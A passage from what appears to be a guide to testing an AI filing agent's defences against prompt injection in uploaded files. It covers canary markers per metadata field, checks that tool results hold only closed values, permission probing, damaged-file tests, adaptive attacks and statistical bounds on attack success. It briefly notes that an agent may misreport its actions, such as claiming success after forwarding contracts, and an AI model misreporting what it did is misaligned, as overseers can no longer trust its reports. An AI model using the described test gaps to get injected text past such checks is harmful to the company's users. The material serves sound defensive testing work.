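| Document | Visible text, white text, comments, tracked changes, speaker notes, image descriptions |
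| Document properties | Title, author, subject, keywords |
| Photograph | Caption, camera model, words in the picture |
| Archive | Names of the files inside, their text, the archive's comment |
| Email | Subject, display name, address, body, attachment names |
| Storage service | File name, folder name, description, custom properties |

The tester then runs ordinary tasks and searches a log of the acting model's input for the markers. The log must contain the exact text the program sent to the model at every step, including instructions and error messages, so a summary or the chat window isn't enough. Because each marker is different, a match identifies the field that leaked.

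Searching for the marker can miss some leaks. A program may shorten a long field, so the marker should be short and close to the start. A program may also encode text for transport, so the tester should decode anything that looks encoded before searching. A text search won't find words in a picture, but the tester can check that the acting model received no images.

The same markers, or at least those in the visible text, should appear in the quarantined model's log. If they don't, the text extractor may have failed, and the lack of markers in the acting model's log isn't evidence that the limit holds.

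Markers only detect copied text, so a second check covers the case where a model paraphrases a file without repeating the marker. The tester goes through every tool result in the acting model's log and confirms that each value is a number in the permitted range, a time, a known identifier or a word from one of the company's lists. Any other value fails the check, whatever its source.

The tester should also use the agent's token to attempt what the design forbids, such as requesting a full email or downloading a file from Drive. The service should refuse each request. If any request succeeds, the permission is wrong, even if the agent has never made such a request.

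### Broken files, new attacks and ordinary work

The next tests send damaged files to the parser inside its sandbox. Useful samples include a PDF that stops halfway, an archive nested 20 levels deep, a spreadsheet with an image file extension, and an archive containing a symbolic link. Each should produce the label "unreadable" without affecting the next file. Marker text near the damaged part will show whether error messages carry text from the file back to the agent.

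Attack testers need to know the design, including the schema and the controller's code, since a real attacker may learn or guess both. They should judge an attack's success by what the controller did, because the agent's text can be misleading. The agent may write "I will forward the contracts" when the controller has refused the call, or report that its task succeeded after sending them. With closed values in place, testers will mostly look for wrong labels, forgotten text fields and misuse of the few permitted actions.

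After each fix, testers should rerun the old attacks and write new ones aimed at the fix. Rerunning only the old ones would show just that the fix handles the attacks that prompted it. Adaptive attacks have defeated most published defences that had looked nearly perfect against a fixed list of attacks.

A design that blocks every attack may still be useless, so the company also needs to measure how well the agent does legitimate work. It can take 200 files that employees have already sorted and run the agent on them at each level of access. Suppose the agent files 61% correctly from receiver-recorded metadata, 96% with a closed category from the quarantined model, and 97% with the full text. The increase from 61% to 96% justifies using the quarantined model. Access to the full text adds only two more correctly filed files. With a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the 96% score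 runs from about 92% to 98%, so the full text may add nothing.

The tester should report accuracy separately for each category, because an average can hide an important failure. Misfiling one legal notice may do more harm than misfiling 20 advertisements. The tester should also report how many files go to an employee, because an agent can score well by sending every difficult file to manual review.

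### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 300 attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate, p, is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, 300 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same bound.

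| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single success in 300 attempts raises the bound to about 1.6%.

A bound of 1% applies to a single attempt. If the agent's true rate is 1%, an outsider who uploads 100 malicious files has a 63% chance that at least one works. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any success in 100 attempts is at most 5%, the testers would need about 5,840 attempts without a success. Limiting uploads from each account takes much less work than running that many tests.

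The attempts also have to be independent. Ten attack texts tried 30 times each make 300 runs, but if a given text either always works or never does, those runs count as only ten independent attempts, and the bound is 26%. Small variations on one idea have the same problem, so it is better to try many different attacks a few times each.

Even 300 independent attempts only support a conclusion about attacks like those in the test. A new method could have a high success rate even if every old one failed. The marker test doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's wording, because it checks whether any text from a given field gets through, but it covers only the fields, formats and routes that the testers tried.

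The results also apply only to the version that the testers used. A new model can change the attack rates, and an update to a storage connector can add a text field to the listing. The company should repeat the marker test after every such change. It can also leave a few marked files in the live folder and have the controller search each prompt for the markers before sending it to the acting model. If a marker appears, the controller stops the agent and reports which field contained the marker.
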